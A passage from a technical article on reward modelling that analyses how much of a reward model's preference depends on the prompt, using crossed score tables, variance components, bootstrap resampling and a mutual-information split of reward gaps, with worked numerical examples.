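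Comparison data can be drawn as a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that raters compared. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that, for items under one prompt, a single set of scores reproduces all the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop in the graph. If we pool the comparisons from all prompts into one graph, the same condition tests whether a prompt-blind function can fit them.

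The refusal example has no loop, so a prompt-blind fit always exists. "Yes" and "No" form a loop because they are compared under two questions. A loop can also pass through three prompts. If A beats B by 1 under one prompt, B beats C by 1 under another, and C beats A by 1 under a third, the gaps sum to 3. A prompt-blind function would make them sum to 0, so none fits, even though no pair occurs twice. This rules out S = 1 for those three responses, but it does not determine S, because the gaps under the other prompts are unknown.

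### What decides the scores under other prompts

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) treats each prompt-response pair as a player in a tournament and describes how sparse the comparisons are. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two language models, had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In reward modelling, each player typically meets one opponent once, so N players have only N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each player from random comparisons would take on the order of N log N of them.

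Reward models can work because they compute the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response together, so similar prompt-response pairs receive similar scores. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding, the reward differences estimated by a suitable neural network converge to the true differences over a large part of the embedding space.

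This theorem does not contradict the existence of r0, because it assumes smoothness and its guarantee covers pairs like those in the training data. How much smoothness constrains the reward for a new prompt-response pair depends on whether similar pairs occurred in training. Suppose a dataset contains hundreds of simple explanations of photosynthesis, all worded differently, which win when a child asks and lose when a botanist asks. The function r0 would have to give very different scores to nearly identical texts, which a smooth function of the response cannot do. Similar responses can therefore provide some of the constraint that identical responses repeated across prompts would provide. But smoothness does little to constrain the score of an essay on photosynthesis given in answer to a question about mortgages, because the data contain no similar pairs. A network can also approximate r0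 from the response alone when the response's wording reveals the prompt it was written for.

Experiments confirm that the data leave much of the reward undetermined. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models that had similar accuracy on data like their training data but diverged on other data. In a summarisation task, two models agreed less when they were pretrained with different random seeds, which suggests that pretraining influences the scores that the annotations leave undetermined.

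In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models with the same base model and training data gave different scores to the same prompt-response pairs. The variance in scores across models averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, and constant offsets could not explain the disagreement. Some of the disagreement may arise because some models spread their scores more widely than others, which does not affect S. Neither study scored a fixed set of responses under several prompts, so neither measured how much S varies between training runs.

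Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the difficulty as a causal inference problem. They contrast the assumptions needed to generalise reliably to new prompt-response pairs with the way developers usually collect data, and they recommend targeted interventions. For S, the relevant intervention is to change the prompt while keeping the responses fixed.

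### Judging the same pair under two prompts

Suppose 90% of raters prefer the simple answer to the technical one under the child's request, and 50% prefer it under the botanist's. The log-odds are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and log(0.5/0.5) = 0. With y1 for the simple answer, y2 for the technical one, and x1 and x2 for the two requests, the interaction contrast is

[r(x1, y1) − r(x1, y2)] − [r(x2, y1) − r(x2, y2)] = 2.20 − 0 = 2.20.

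Any constants c(x1) and c(x2) cancel within the brackets, and the response terms cancel between the brackets, so only h contributes. The average gap of 1.10 equals g(y1) − g(y2). If the two requests are equally common, g and h are both ±0.55, so S is 0.5.

A conventional dataset would contain only the child's comparison, with its gap of 2.20. The botanist's gap could then also be 2.20, which would make S equal to 1, or it could be −2.20, which would make S equal to 0.

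The design needs repeated labels. The standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 1/√(N p(1 − p)) for N independent labels and a true probability p. With 100 labels under each request, the contrast of 2.20 has a standard error of 0.39. With ten under each, the standard error is about 1.2, which is too large to distinguish the contrast from zero reliably. If each comparison has only one or two labels, an analyst has to pool many pairs.

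With more than two responses, raters need not judge every pair. Under each prompt, the compared pairs must form a connected graph, meaning that a chain of them links any two of the chosen responses. Adding the log-odds along the chain gives the score gap between the responses at its ends. If the responses under some prompt fall into two groups with no comparison between them, adding a constant to every score in one group leaves the likelihood unchanged but alters g and h, and generally S. Four responses and five prompts thus require at least 15 comparisons (three per prompt) out of a possible 30, each with enough labels. Developers can also train on these comparisons, particularly where the preferred response changes with the prompt.

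### Gaps that grow with training

The calculation above starts from known probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison, so the observed win rate is always 0 or 1. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that fitting such labels without regularisation (any restraint on extreme fits) can push the gaps towards infinity, because the loss −log σ(gap) keeps falling as the gap widens. An unregularised best fit with a separate score for each item is finite only if the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that however the items are split into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other. Two responses with a single label between them cannot meet this condition.

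In practice training stops long before infinity, so the size of the gap depends on when it stops. Consider an idealised case in which one gap starts at 0 and widens at the rate 1 − σ(gap), the steepness of the loss. Integrating 1/(1 − σ(u)) = 1 + exp(u) from 0 to d gives the time needed to reach a gap of d:

d + exp(d) − 1.

This is about 8 units for a gap of 2, 58 for a gap of 4 and 408 for a gap of 6.

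S would stay the same if all gaps grew in proportion, but they don't when some labels are unanimous and others are split. Suppose raters always choose the simple answer for the child but choose it 70% of the time for the botanist. The botanist's gap settles at log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, while the child's keeps growing. Even though the labels don't change, S falls from 0.86 when the child's gap is 2 to 0.70 when it is 4 and 0.64 when it is 6, and it approaches 0.5 with further training.

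Kaufmann and colleagues argue that smooth neural networks usually keep reward gaps finite and informative. In their tests on synthetic data with known utilities, the gap sizes in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model correlated with the true sizes. This gives some reason to trust large differences between gaps, but it doesn't guarantee that gaps under different prompts are on exactly the same scale.

The size of a reward difference can be measured only because the labels are noisy. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can contain more information than noiseless ones, which reveal only the order of the two options. If errors follow the assumed formula and raters judge each pair many times, the frequency with which they choose the worse option also reveals how close the two options are. Preference datasets rarely satisfy both conditions. When only the order is known, an analyst can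 establish an interaction within a pair only if the order reverses between prompts.

### Careless raters and mixed populations

Differences in rater noise between prompts distort S even with unlimited labels. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where Δ is the reward gap a rater would perceive after careful thought, β is the attention the comparison receives, and η is a default bias from habit, format or presentation order. If β is the same everywhere and η is zero, the fitted rewards are a multiple of the true ones and S is correct.

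Suppose instead that the simple answer leads by 2 under both requests, so the true S is 1, but raters give the botanist's request only a quarter as much attention as the other. The log-odds are then 2 and 0.5, which gives an S of 0.74. The difference in attention has produced an interaction that isn't in the raters' considered preferences.

A default pull can have the opposite effect. If the considered gaps are 2 for the child and −2 for the botanist, the true S is 0. Raters who skim (β = 0.25) and habitually favour the shorter, simpler answer (η = 1) produce log-odds of 1.5 and 0.5, which raise S to 0.8. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will prefer the simple answer for both the child and the botanist. Its high S would then come from the labelling rather than from a failure of the training. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot generally separate reward, attention and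 defaults.

Attention can differ greatly between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between tilted bars with known differences in quality. Every participant faced the same differences, but the estimated β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. The task tests vision, so this sixfold range may not carry over to judgements of text.

Bradley-Terry training can also misrank responses when raters pay more attention to some pairs than others under the same prompt. In Xing's example, three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. In each pair, most raters choose the better response. But if each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of 2.67ε, B a score of 3.33ε and C a score of 0, so B ranks above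 A.

This result has a consequence for S that Xing does not discuss. Suppose raters behave this way under two prompts, but under the second prompt the dataset contains only A against B and B against C. These pairs form no loop, so the fit is exact and the scores are 6ε, 5ε and 0. A trails B by 0.67ε under the first prompt and leads it by ε under the second. A reversal like this is normally the most robust evidence of interaction, but here it arises because the developers collected different pairs. Using the same pairs in the same proportions under every prompt prevents this.

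Real votes show such loops, but the effect is small. In 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models, Xing found that loops no set of scores can reproduce accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The votes compare models across many prompts, so the excess may come from models that do better on some prompts than on others.

Differences in taste among raters cause similar distortions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that a fitted reward approximates the preference probabilities of the whole rater population, not any individual rater's reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling their preferences does not recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function.

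Pooling can even produce an interaction when no rater takes the prompt into account. Suppose one group of raters always favours the simple answer by 2 points and another always favours the technical answer by 2. If the first group supplies 80% of the ratings for the child's request and 20% for the botanist's, about 73% of labels favour the simple answer for the child and 27% for the botanist. The log-odds are 0.99 and −0.99, so S is 0, although it is 1 for every individual rater. This could easily happen if developers send technical prompts to specialists. Randomly assigning raters to prompts removes the problem.

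Random assignment does not reveal the groups themselves. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices from a mixed population cannot identify its distribution of preferences, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. For example, an even split on a comparison could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups disagree strongly.

### Anchors, response times and comparisons across prompts

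Developers can collect other kinds of labels, but these help determine the scale of the scores more than the split between the two components. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which a response's value varies between judgements, with mean r(x, y) and standard deviation s(x, y). The preference probability depends on the difference in means divided by the combined spread, so multiplying r and s by the same positive number leaves the probability unchanged.

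Because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the multiplier can also differ between prompts, and then it affects S. If the gap is 2 under each of two prompts, S is 1. Halving both r and s under one prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged but reduces that prompt's gap to 1, and S falls to 0.9. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this ambiguity by assuming the same amount of noise everywhere.

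Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with two anchor labels per response, which record whether its value exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. If 84% of judgements put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If 69% put it above 0 and 50% still put it above 1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. These labels identify the mean and spread for the kinds of prompt-response pairs that occur in the data. They don't determine scores under other prompts, since r0 with a matching spread also fits the anchors. Fang and colleagues took their anchor labels from other reward models and language-model judges, so errors in those models' judgements carry over to the scale.

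Response times also give information about the size of a gap. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equal and 1.4 seconds when they were furthest apart. Kaufmann and colleagues use such signals to rank comparisons by strength, but only within groups such as the work of a single annotator, because some people are faster than others. On synthetic data, their method needed 61% to 83% of the training data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If one annotator judges the same pair under two prompts, the two response times could indicate which gap is larger, provided the difference isn't just due to one prompt taking longer to read.

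Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts. They argue that two responses to one prompt are often close in quality, which leads to labelling errors, and prove that pairs drawn across prompts differ more in reward on average. In their experiments, a stronger reward model served as the annotator and labelled 40,000 pairs for each of six base models on two datasets. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs were better at picking the best of 500 responses. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar and shrank when they differed widely.

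Comparisons between responses to different prompts tie the prompts to a common level, so the constants c(x) are no longer free. But each response still appears only with its own prompt, and r0 fits the labels exactly as well as r does. It is also less clear what a human rater would mean by preferring a poem to tax advice. An artificial annotator can score both, but if it learned only from within-prompt comparisons, its training did not determine the relative level of those scores.

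A different cross-prompt question would help identify the split. Raters could see one answer with two requests and say which request it suits better. The log-odds would estimate r(x1, y1) − r(x2, y1) for the simple answer y1 and r(x1, y2) − r(x2, y2) for the technical answer y2. Subtracting the second difference from the first cancels the prompt terms and leaves the same interaction contrast as before. These judgements do not determine the average gap between the answers, so estimating S would still require comparing the two answers under at least one of the requests.

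## Scoring a crossed table and estimating the shares

Estimating S for a trained reward model requires no human judgements. The analyst has the model score every chosen response under every chosen prompt, then calculates S from this crossed table.

### A worked example

Take three prompts (A, B and C) and three sibling responses that could sensibly answer all of them:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Mean |
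|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Prompt B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Prompt C | 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Mean | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

1. Draw the prompts and responses at random from the reference distribution.
2. Score all nine cells, using the chat format of the reward model's training data.
3. Subtract each prompt's mean from its row. The rows become (3, −1, −2), (1, 0, −1) and (2, 1, −3). This removes the overall mean and the prompt term.
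4. Average the columns of the centred table, which gives 2, 0 and −2. Their squares add up to 8, and multiplying by the three prompts gives the sum of squares for responses, 24. Subtracting the column averages from the centred rows leaves (1, −1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), whose squares add up to 6. This is the sum of squares for the interaction.
5. Divide each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of values that can vary freely. The three column averages add up to zero, so two are free and the mean square for responses is 24/2 = 12. The rows and columns of the remainder also add up to zero, so four cells are free and the mean square for the interaction is 6/4 = 1.5.
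6. Correct for sampling. The estimate of Var h is 1.5, and the estimate of Var g is (12 − 1.5)/3 = 3.5. Hence S = 3.5/(3.5 + 1.5) = 0.70.
7. Attach an interval by resampling the prompts and the responses.

S does not use the prompts' sum of squares, which is 3 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 6. Adding 10 to every score under prompt A raises that sum to 266, so the responses' fraction of the total sum of squares falls from 24/36 (0.67) to 24/296 (0.08). S stays at 0.70 because the centred rows do not change.

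### Correcting for a small number of prompts

Without the correction in step 6, S would be 24/(24 + 6) = 0.80. This is too high if the three prompts are a sample. A response's interaction term averages to zero over all prompts but not over three of them, so each column mean contains a leftover with variance Var h/3. The column means 5, 3 and 1 have a variance of 4, and subtracting 1.5/3 leaves 3.5. With k prompts, the uncorrected ratio works out as

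S + (1 − S)/k,

where S is the corrected estimate. A reward model with no response term at all would therefore appear to have an S of about 0.5 in tables with two prompts and 0.1 in tables with ten. Adding responses does nothing to reduce this bias.

The correction is wrong if A, B and C are the only prompts of interest. S is then 0.80, because there are no other prompts over which the leftover could cancel. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a complete population of this kind in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. They put every combination of three months into a prompt, 1,728 in all, and decomposed the language models' internal activations into main effects and interactions. The averages cover every combination, so the decomposition is an exact identity and needs no sampling correction.

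The earlier table with scores of 6, 2, 1 and 3 was also treated as a complete population, with an S of 0.1. If its two prompts were a sample from many, the estimate of Var g would be (1 − 9)/2 = −4, and the estimate of S would be −0.8. An estimate from two prompts can be negative even though a variance cannot. When averaging over many small tables, the analyst should keep the negative estimates, because replacing them with zero removes errors on one side only and pushes the average up.

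Averaging Var g and Var h over the tables before dividing also keeps tables with little variation from distorting S. Suppose one table has Var g = 9 and Var h = 1, and another has Var g = 0.01 and Var h = 0.09. Their separate values of S are 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5 even though the second table contains hardly any variation. Averaging the variances first gives 0.89. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how far rewording a question changes a language model's accuracy, and it also adds up the variance components over benchmarks before dividing.

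### The same estimate from covariances

A second formula gives the same S and makes its meaning easier to see. Draw two prompts x and x′ independently, and a response Y. The centred scores are g(Y) + h(x, Y) and g(Y) + h(x′, Y). Averaged over prompts and responses, their product is Var g, because every product that contains h averages to zero over prompts for each fixed response. The average square of one centred score is Var g + Var h. Hence

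S = (average covariance between the scores under two prompts) / (average variance of the scores under one prompt).

In the example, the covariance is 2.5 for A and B, 5.5 for A and C, and 2.5 for B and C, with an average of 3.5. The variances under the three prompts are 7, 1 and 7, with an average of 5, so the ratio is again 0.70.

The agreement is exact in any full table. If M_R and M_I are the mean squares of responses and interaction, the k variances add up to M_R + (k − 1)M_I, here 12 + 3 = 15. All k² covariances, counting each prompt with itself, add up to kM_R, here 36. Subtracting the variances leaves the k(k − 1) covariances between different prompts, and their average is (M_R − M_I)/k, the estimate of Var g from step 6. Statistical packages compute the same ratio as the consistency form of the intraclass correlation, with responses as the subjects and prompts as the raters.

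The separate covariances are also worth checking. If a block of prompts has high covariances within it and negative covariances with the other prompts in the table, this suggests two groups of requests that favour opposite responses, which the average alone would not show.

### Scoring only some of the cells

Sensitivity analysts use the covariance formula to study simulations that are slow to run. They run the simulation twice, keeping one input frozen and redrawing the others. *Pick and freeze estimation of sensitivity indices* (2014) gives the lemma behind this: if the inputs are independent, the covariance of the two outputs equals the variance of the average output given the frozen input. For a reward model with the response frozen and the prompt redrawn, the covariance is Var g. The companion formula, which Owen gives for Sobol's upper index, takes half the mean squared difference between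 two runs that differ in only one input. With the prompt frozen and the response redrawn, it gives Var g + Var h.

Neither formula needs a full table. According to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), estimating one index from n pairs of runs takes 2n evaluations, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Asymptotic normality and efficiency of two Sobol index estimators* (2013) shows that the estimates become normally distributed in large samples, which allows approximate confidence intervals to be calculated.

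Raw scores are a poor input for this method, however, because they still contain the prompt constants. The usual covariance estimate subtracts the square of an estimated mean, and Owen shows that this makes the estimate too low, on average, by the variance of that mean. If Var g and Var h are both 1, Var a is 100, and there are 100 pairs, the mean of all 200 scores has a variance of (100 + 2 × 1 + 1)/200, or about 0.5. The estimate of Var g would then average about 0.5 instead of 1.

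Scoring four cells at a time avoids the problem. Draw two prompts and two responses, and let D and D′ be the gap between the responses under the first and the second prompt. Any constants cancel within each gap. The average of DD′ is 2 Var g and the average of D² is 2(Var g + Var h), so dividing the first by the second gives S. In other words, S is the correlation between a random pair's reward gap under one random prompt and its gap under another. (This adapts the pick-freeze idea to reward gaps; the step is a short derivation from the zero-mean conditions.)

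Sparse sampling is useful when scoring takes a lot of work or the population is large. Crossing 1,000 prompts with 1,000 responses takes a million scores, while 1,000 sets of four cells take 4,000. For sibling responses, the same 4,000 scores cover either 200 original prompts with a table of five prompts by four responses each, or 1,000 original prompts with a two-by-two table each. The small tables represent the variety of subjects better, but they require 2,000 related prompts in total instead of 1,000, and a single two-by-two table can't show whether an interaction comes from one odd response or one odd prompt. Full tables are better when writing the prompts takes more work than scoring them.

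Tables with a few cells missing by accident need more care than tables that are sparse by design. Gao and Owen (2016), in *Efficient moment calculations for variance components in large unbalanced crossed random effects*, estimate the three variances from sums of squared differences within rows, within columns and over the whole table. Their method handles any pattern of gaps if the cells are missing at random. On the full example it reproduces 3.5 and 1.5. If the score of −1 is missing, it gives an S of 0.51, and if the scores under prompt A also rise by 10, S drops to −0.96. This happens because Gao and Owen model prompt effects as random draws with a modest variance, which suits film ratings but not the arbitrary constants of a Bradley-Terry model. Those constants cancel out of the estimate of Var g in a full table but affect it in an incomplete one. Computing each covariance over the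 responses that two prompts share removes them, so S is 0.59 with or without the extra 10 points. This still differs from the full table's 0.70 because the missing score was the lowest in the table.

### How often a new prompt reverses a preference

The correlation between gaps makes it possible to translate S into behaviour. Suppose the gaps D and D′ follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Scale both to a variance of 1 and write

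D = U and D′ = S·U + √(1 − S²)·V,

where U and V are independent standard Gaussian variables. The point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. D is positive on one half of the plane, and D′ is positive on the same half turned through the angle θ whose cosine is S. The signs differ in two wedges of angle θ each, out of a full turn of 2π. Two random prompts therefore put a random pair of responses in different orders with probability

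arccos(S)/π.

| S | Probability of a different order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 |

Even with an S of 0.9, a reward model reverses the order of one pair of responses in seven when the prompt changes. Most of these reversals involve responses with nearly equal scores, where a small interaction is enough to change the order.

The formula can also be badly wrong. In the worked example, S is 0.70 and the formula predicts reversals in a quarter of cases, but all three prompts rank the responses in the same order because the interaction changes only the size of the gaps. Heavy tails can make the formula overestimate reversals by even more. Suppose the response terms contribute a gap of 1 or −1 and the interaction is usually zero, but under one prompt in a hundred it adds 30 or −30 with equal chance. The variances of the two parts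 are 1 and 9, so S is 0.1 and the formula predicts reversals in 47% of cases, while the true rate is 1%.

The formula is therefore most useful as a baseline for the actual number of reversals. A count far below the prediction means that the prompt mainly changes the size of the gaps between responses rather than their order, or that a few extreme cells dominate the variance. For best-of-N sampling, the relevant count is how often the top response changes. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) notes more generally that Sobol' indices describe fluctuations around the mean and are less suited to questions about the tails.

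### Resampling prompts and responses

A table of 50 prompts and 10 responses has 500 scores, but its response term is estimated from only ten responses. Resampling single cells ignores this. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) calculated that, for the average of 100 million Netflix film ratings, resampling single ratings understates the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,200. His alternative draws rows and columns independently, each with replacement, and keeps the cells where they cross. If a prompt is drawn twice and a response three times, their cell counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains for an experiment with participants and words.

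McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method is exactly right for crossed data, but the pigeonhole bootstrap errs by overstating the variance, which is the safer direction. For the average score in the 50-by-10 table, it overstates the variance due to responses by about 4%, whereas resampling single cells understates it by a factor of 50. Owen and Eckles (2012) report in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* that the overstatement reaches a factor of three only if the interaction dominates.

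These results concern averages, but S compares prompts with each other, so it needs an extra precaution: the covariances should be averaged only over pairs of different original prompts. Suppose a resample of the worked example contains prompt A twice, prompt B once and each response once. The covariance between the two copies of A is 7, the variance under A. Including it gives an average covariance of (7 + 2.5 + 2.5)/3 = 4 and an S of 0.80, while excluding it gives an average of 2.5 and an S of 0.50. Over many resamples, the copies raise S by about (1 − S)/k, which restores the bias that step 6 removed and makes the interval too high, most visibly with few prompts. Owen and Eckles offer a convenient variant that gives every row and every column a random weight instead of copying it, so that each prompt appears once.

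*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid in large samples for averages and for smooth functions of the distribution of the cells. This does not settle whether it is valid for S, which also depends on which cells share a row or a column. A simple check is to recompute S with one prompt or response left out at a time. In the example, S ranges from 0.63 to 0.79 when prompts are left out and from 0.50 to 0.83 when responses are, so the table is too small to draw conclusions from.

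Gao and Owen's large-sample formula is useful for planning a larger table. With n responses, the standard error of Var g is about √((κ + 2)/n) times Var g, where κ is the excess kurtosis of the response terms, a measure of heavy tails that is 0 for a Gaussian distribution. With 100 responses, the standard error is 14% of Var g if κ is 0 and 35% if κ is 10. If S is 0.7 and Var h is known accurately, the corresponding standard errors of S are about 0.03 and 0.07. The formula assumes that interactions in different cells are independent. If all requests from botanists shift the scores in the same way, the uncertainty is larger.

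When the data consist of many small tables, one for each original prompt, the siblings in a table form a cluster because they share a subject, and anything unusual about that subject affects them all. The analyst should therefore resample whole tables. If the results for four siblings always move together, treating them as four independent observations makes the interval half as wide as it should be. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resample conversation groups for this reason, and repeat the two-way decomposition in every resample. Such an interval applies to one trained reward model. To compare training methods, they also train five copies with different random seeds and resample the seeds independently of the prompts.

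### Paraphrases as a floor

A low S may mean that a reward model adapts its preferences to what the prompt asks for. It may also mean that the scores react to irrelevant details of the wording. Both effects end up in h, but paraphrases can separate them. Arora and colleagues used the same idea in their study of months, writing each prompt in ten versions that differed only in the name, the event and the dates, none of which affected the answer.

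Suppose a reworded version of prompt A gives the three responses scores of 6, 4 and 2. Centred, these are (2, 0, −2), compared with (3, −1, −2) for the original wording. The differences are 1, −1 and 0, with a variance of 1. Both wordings contribute to the differences, so the variance due to one wording is half of that, or 0.5. If the other prompts behave similarly, 0.5 of the interaction variance of 1.5 comes from wording and 1.0 from meaning. Leaving out the wording part would raise S from 0.70 to 3.5/4.5 = 0.78.

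Any table with one wording per prompt would show an interaction variance of about 0.5 even if all the prompts meant the same. A table whose interaction variance barely exceeds 0.5 therefore gives no evidence that the reward model responds to meaning. Reporting separate variances for response, meaning and wording prevents readers from mistaking sensitivity to wording for sensitivity to meaning.

The floor seems to be low in existing reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored responses under three paraphrases of each prompt and found that wording accounted for 1% to 5% of the total variance in seven models. The total includes differences between prompts, so wording can account for a larger share of the within-prompt variance. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the model at 5%, about 55% of the variance lay within prompts, so wording could account for up to 9% of the within-prompt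 variance. That figure would be lower if part of the wording effect shifted all the responses to a prompt together.

A paraphrase has to preserve everything that could affect the preference. If a language model drops "to a child" from "explain photosynthesis to a child", a real change of preference counts as noise and the floor comes out too high. Romanou and colleagues checked that their rewordings kept the correct answer the same and lost no information needed to answer. A language model judged 100 examples of each type of change on each benchmark, and three experts labelled 35 examples each of the riskiest types. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all crucial information. For preferences, the criterion must also cover the requested length, tone and audience.

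Paraphrases written by a language model can also make the floor too low. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging misspellings and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the most damaging paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4. Romanou and colleagues suggest that machine paraphrasing may standardise the language and so make questions easier. They tested models that answer questions, not reward models, but an analyst whose prompts come from real users should include some with typing errors.

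### Outliers, formatting and categories

Because variances depend on squares, one extreme score can change S substantially. If prompt C gives response 3 a score of −10 instead of −1, S falls from 0.70 to 0.35, although the responses keep the same order under every prompt. A response that scores terribly under all prompts raises S, as the string of gibberish did. The analyst should list the cells and columns with the largest squared contributions, read the corresponding texts, and report S with and without them. A large change in S with little change in the rate of reversals typically indicates an outlier.

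Formatting errors can look like findings about the reward model. Reward models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's words from the answer. If the analyst's format omits or misplaces these markers, the model may fail to distinguish the prompt from the response, which shrinks the interaction and raises S. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that even one missing marker at the end can matter. Cutting off long inputs tends to lower S, because a response may fit in full after a short prompt but lose its last paragraph after a long one, and the difference in score looks like an interaction. In conversations with several turns, the prompt is everything before the final answer. Giving 17 models only the user's last message changed the scores by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model.

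The best way to test the format is to reproduce a published result before scoring the table. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came within one percentage point in twelve comparisons with published scores on RewardBench and its successor, which test whether reward models prefer the better of several responses. They also rescored three models on different hardware at higher numerical precision, and the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or more. Rounding therefore contributes almost nothing to h. Language models that give ratings as text, however, can rate the same input differently from run to run. Without repeated runs, this randomness counts as interaction and lowers S.

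S for a mixed set of prompts can be very different from S within each category of prompt. In the earlier table, the order reverses between the child and the botanist. If the set contains many such requests from children and equally many from botanists, S is still 0 overall, but it is 1 within each category, because every child's request gives the same gap and so does every botanist's. Readers might conclude that the model ignores the prompt if they saw only the category values, or that its preferences change from one request to the next if they saw only the overall value. Also reporting the average covariance between prompts from different categories resolves the contradiction. Here it is negative and as large in magnitude as the variance within a category, because of the reversal.

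## Splitting reward gaps by mutual information

A crossed table gives one share for a whole set of responses. Mao and colleagues instead split the reward gap of a single pair of responses, and they average preference probabilities over prompts rather than scores. For a pair y1 and y2, let D(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) be the reward gap under prompt x. They write it as

D(x) = R(x) + F(x),

where R is the prompt-related gap and F is the prompt-free gap. On a conference slide, Mao and colleagues put the two parts as questions. F answers which response the reward model prefers when the prompt is unknown, and R answers what a known prompt adds to that preference.

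Many splits satisfy the equation. F could be any constant, for example, with R adjusted to make up the difference. The method uses information theory to choose among these splits.

### Random labels for each part

The Bradley-Terry formula turns any gap into a random label, which is 1 if y1 wins and 0 if y2 wins. The method defines four such labels:

| Label | Preference it represents | Probability that it is 1 |
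|---|---|---|
| W | Full reward | σ(D(x)) |
| W̃ | Full reward, averaged over prompts | Average of σ(D(X)) over the prompts for this pair |
| Z | Prompt-related part | σ(R(x)) |
| Z̃ | Prompt-free part | σ(F(x)) |

In the reversing table, the simple answer leads by 2 points for the child and trails by 2 for the botanist. W favours the simple answer 88% of the time under the child's request and 12% under the botanist's. If the two requests are equally common, W̃ favours it 50% of the time under either request.

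The average in W̃ runs over P(x given y1, y2), the probability that x is the prompt when these two responses form a pair. The average includes prompts under which y2 is better. Mao and colleagues point out that if it covered only prompts under which y1 had won, the probabilities of "y1 beats y2" and "y2 beats y1" would not sum to 1.

To compare labels, the method uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is

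MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B),

where H is Shannon's entropy. For a label that is 1 with probability q, the entropy is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). This is 0 when the label is constant and reaches its maximum, log 2, when q is 1/2. Mutual information is 0 exactly when the two quantities are independent. Here the randomness comes both from drawing a prompt and a pair from the dataset and from the labels themselves.

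Mao and colleagues impose two conditions:

- **MI(Z; W̃) = 0.** The prompt-related label carries no information about the preference averaged over prompts.
- **MI(Z̃; W̃) = MI(Z̃; W).** The prompt-free label carries no more information about the full preference than about the averaged one.

The equality between Z̃'s two mutual informations rules out putting the whole gap into F. Suppose F = D and R = 0 in the reversing example. Z is then a fair coin flip, so it is independent of W̃ as required. But Z̃ now varies with the prompt in the same way as W. It agrees with W 79% of the time and with W̃ only 50% of the time, so the equality fails.

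Another useless split satisfies both conditions. Let R be +∞ for every prompt and pair, and let F be −∞. Z is then always 1 and Z̃ is always 0. A constant shares no information with anything, so all three mutual informations are zero, although neither part describes the reward model's preferences. (This requires listing each pair in a fixed order, since swapping the two responses reverses the sign of every gap.)

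Mao and colleagues exclude the infinite split by choosing R to maximise H(Z) subject to both conditions. This split makes Z constant, which gives it zero entropy, so it is the worst possible choice.

### From entropy to a balance rule

Solving this optimisation problem directly could require training further reward models. Two theorems avoid that.

**Theorem 1.** If the prompt-free reward depends only on the response, then MI(Z̃; W̃) = MI(Z̃; W).

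For a fixed pair, the probability that Z̃ is 1 is the same for every prompt. The probability that Z̃ and W are both 1, averaged over prompts, is therefore σ(F) times the average of σ(D(X)). Replacing W by W̃ gives the same product. The other three combinations of labels work the same way, so Z̃ has the same joint distribution with W as with W̃.

**Theorem 2.** If the rewards are bounded, there is a split that satisfies both conditions and has

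E[σ(R(X)) given y1, y2] = 1/2 for every pair (y1, y2),

and this split maximises H(Z).

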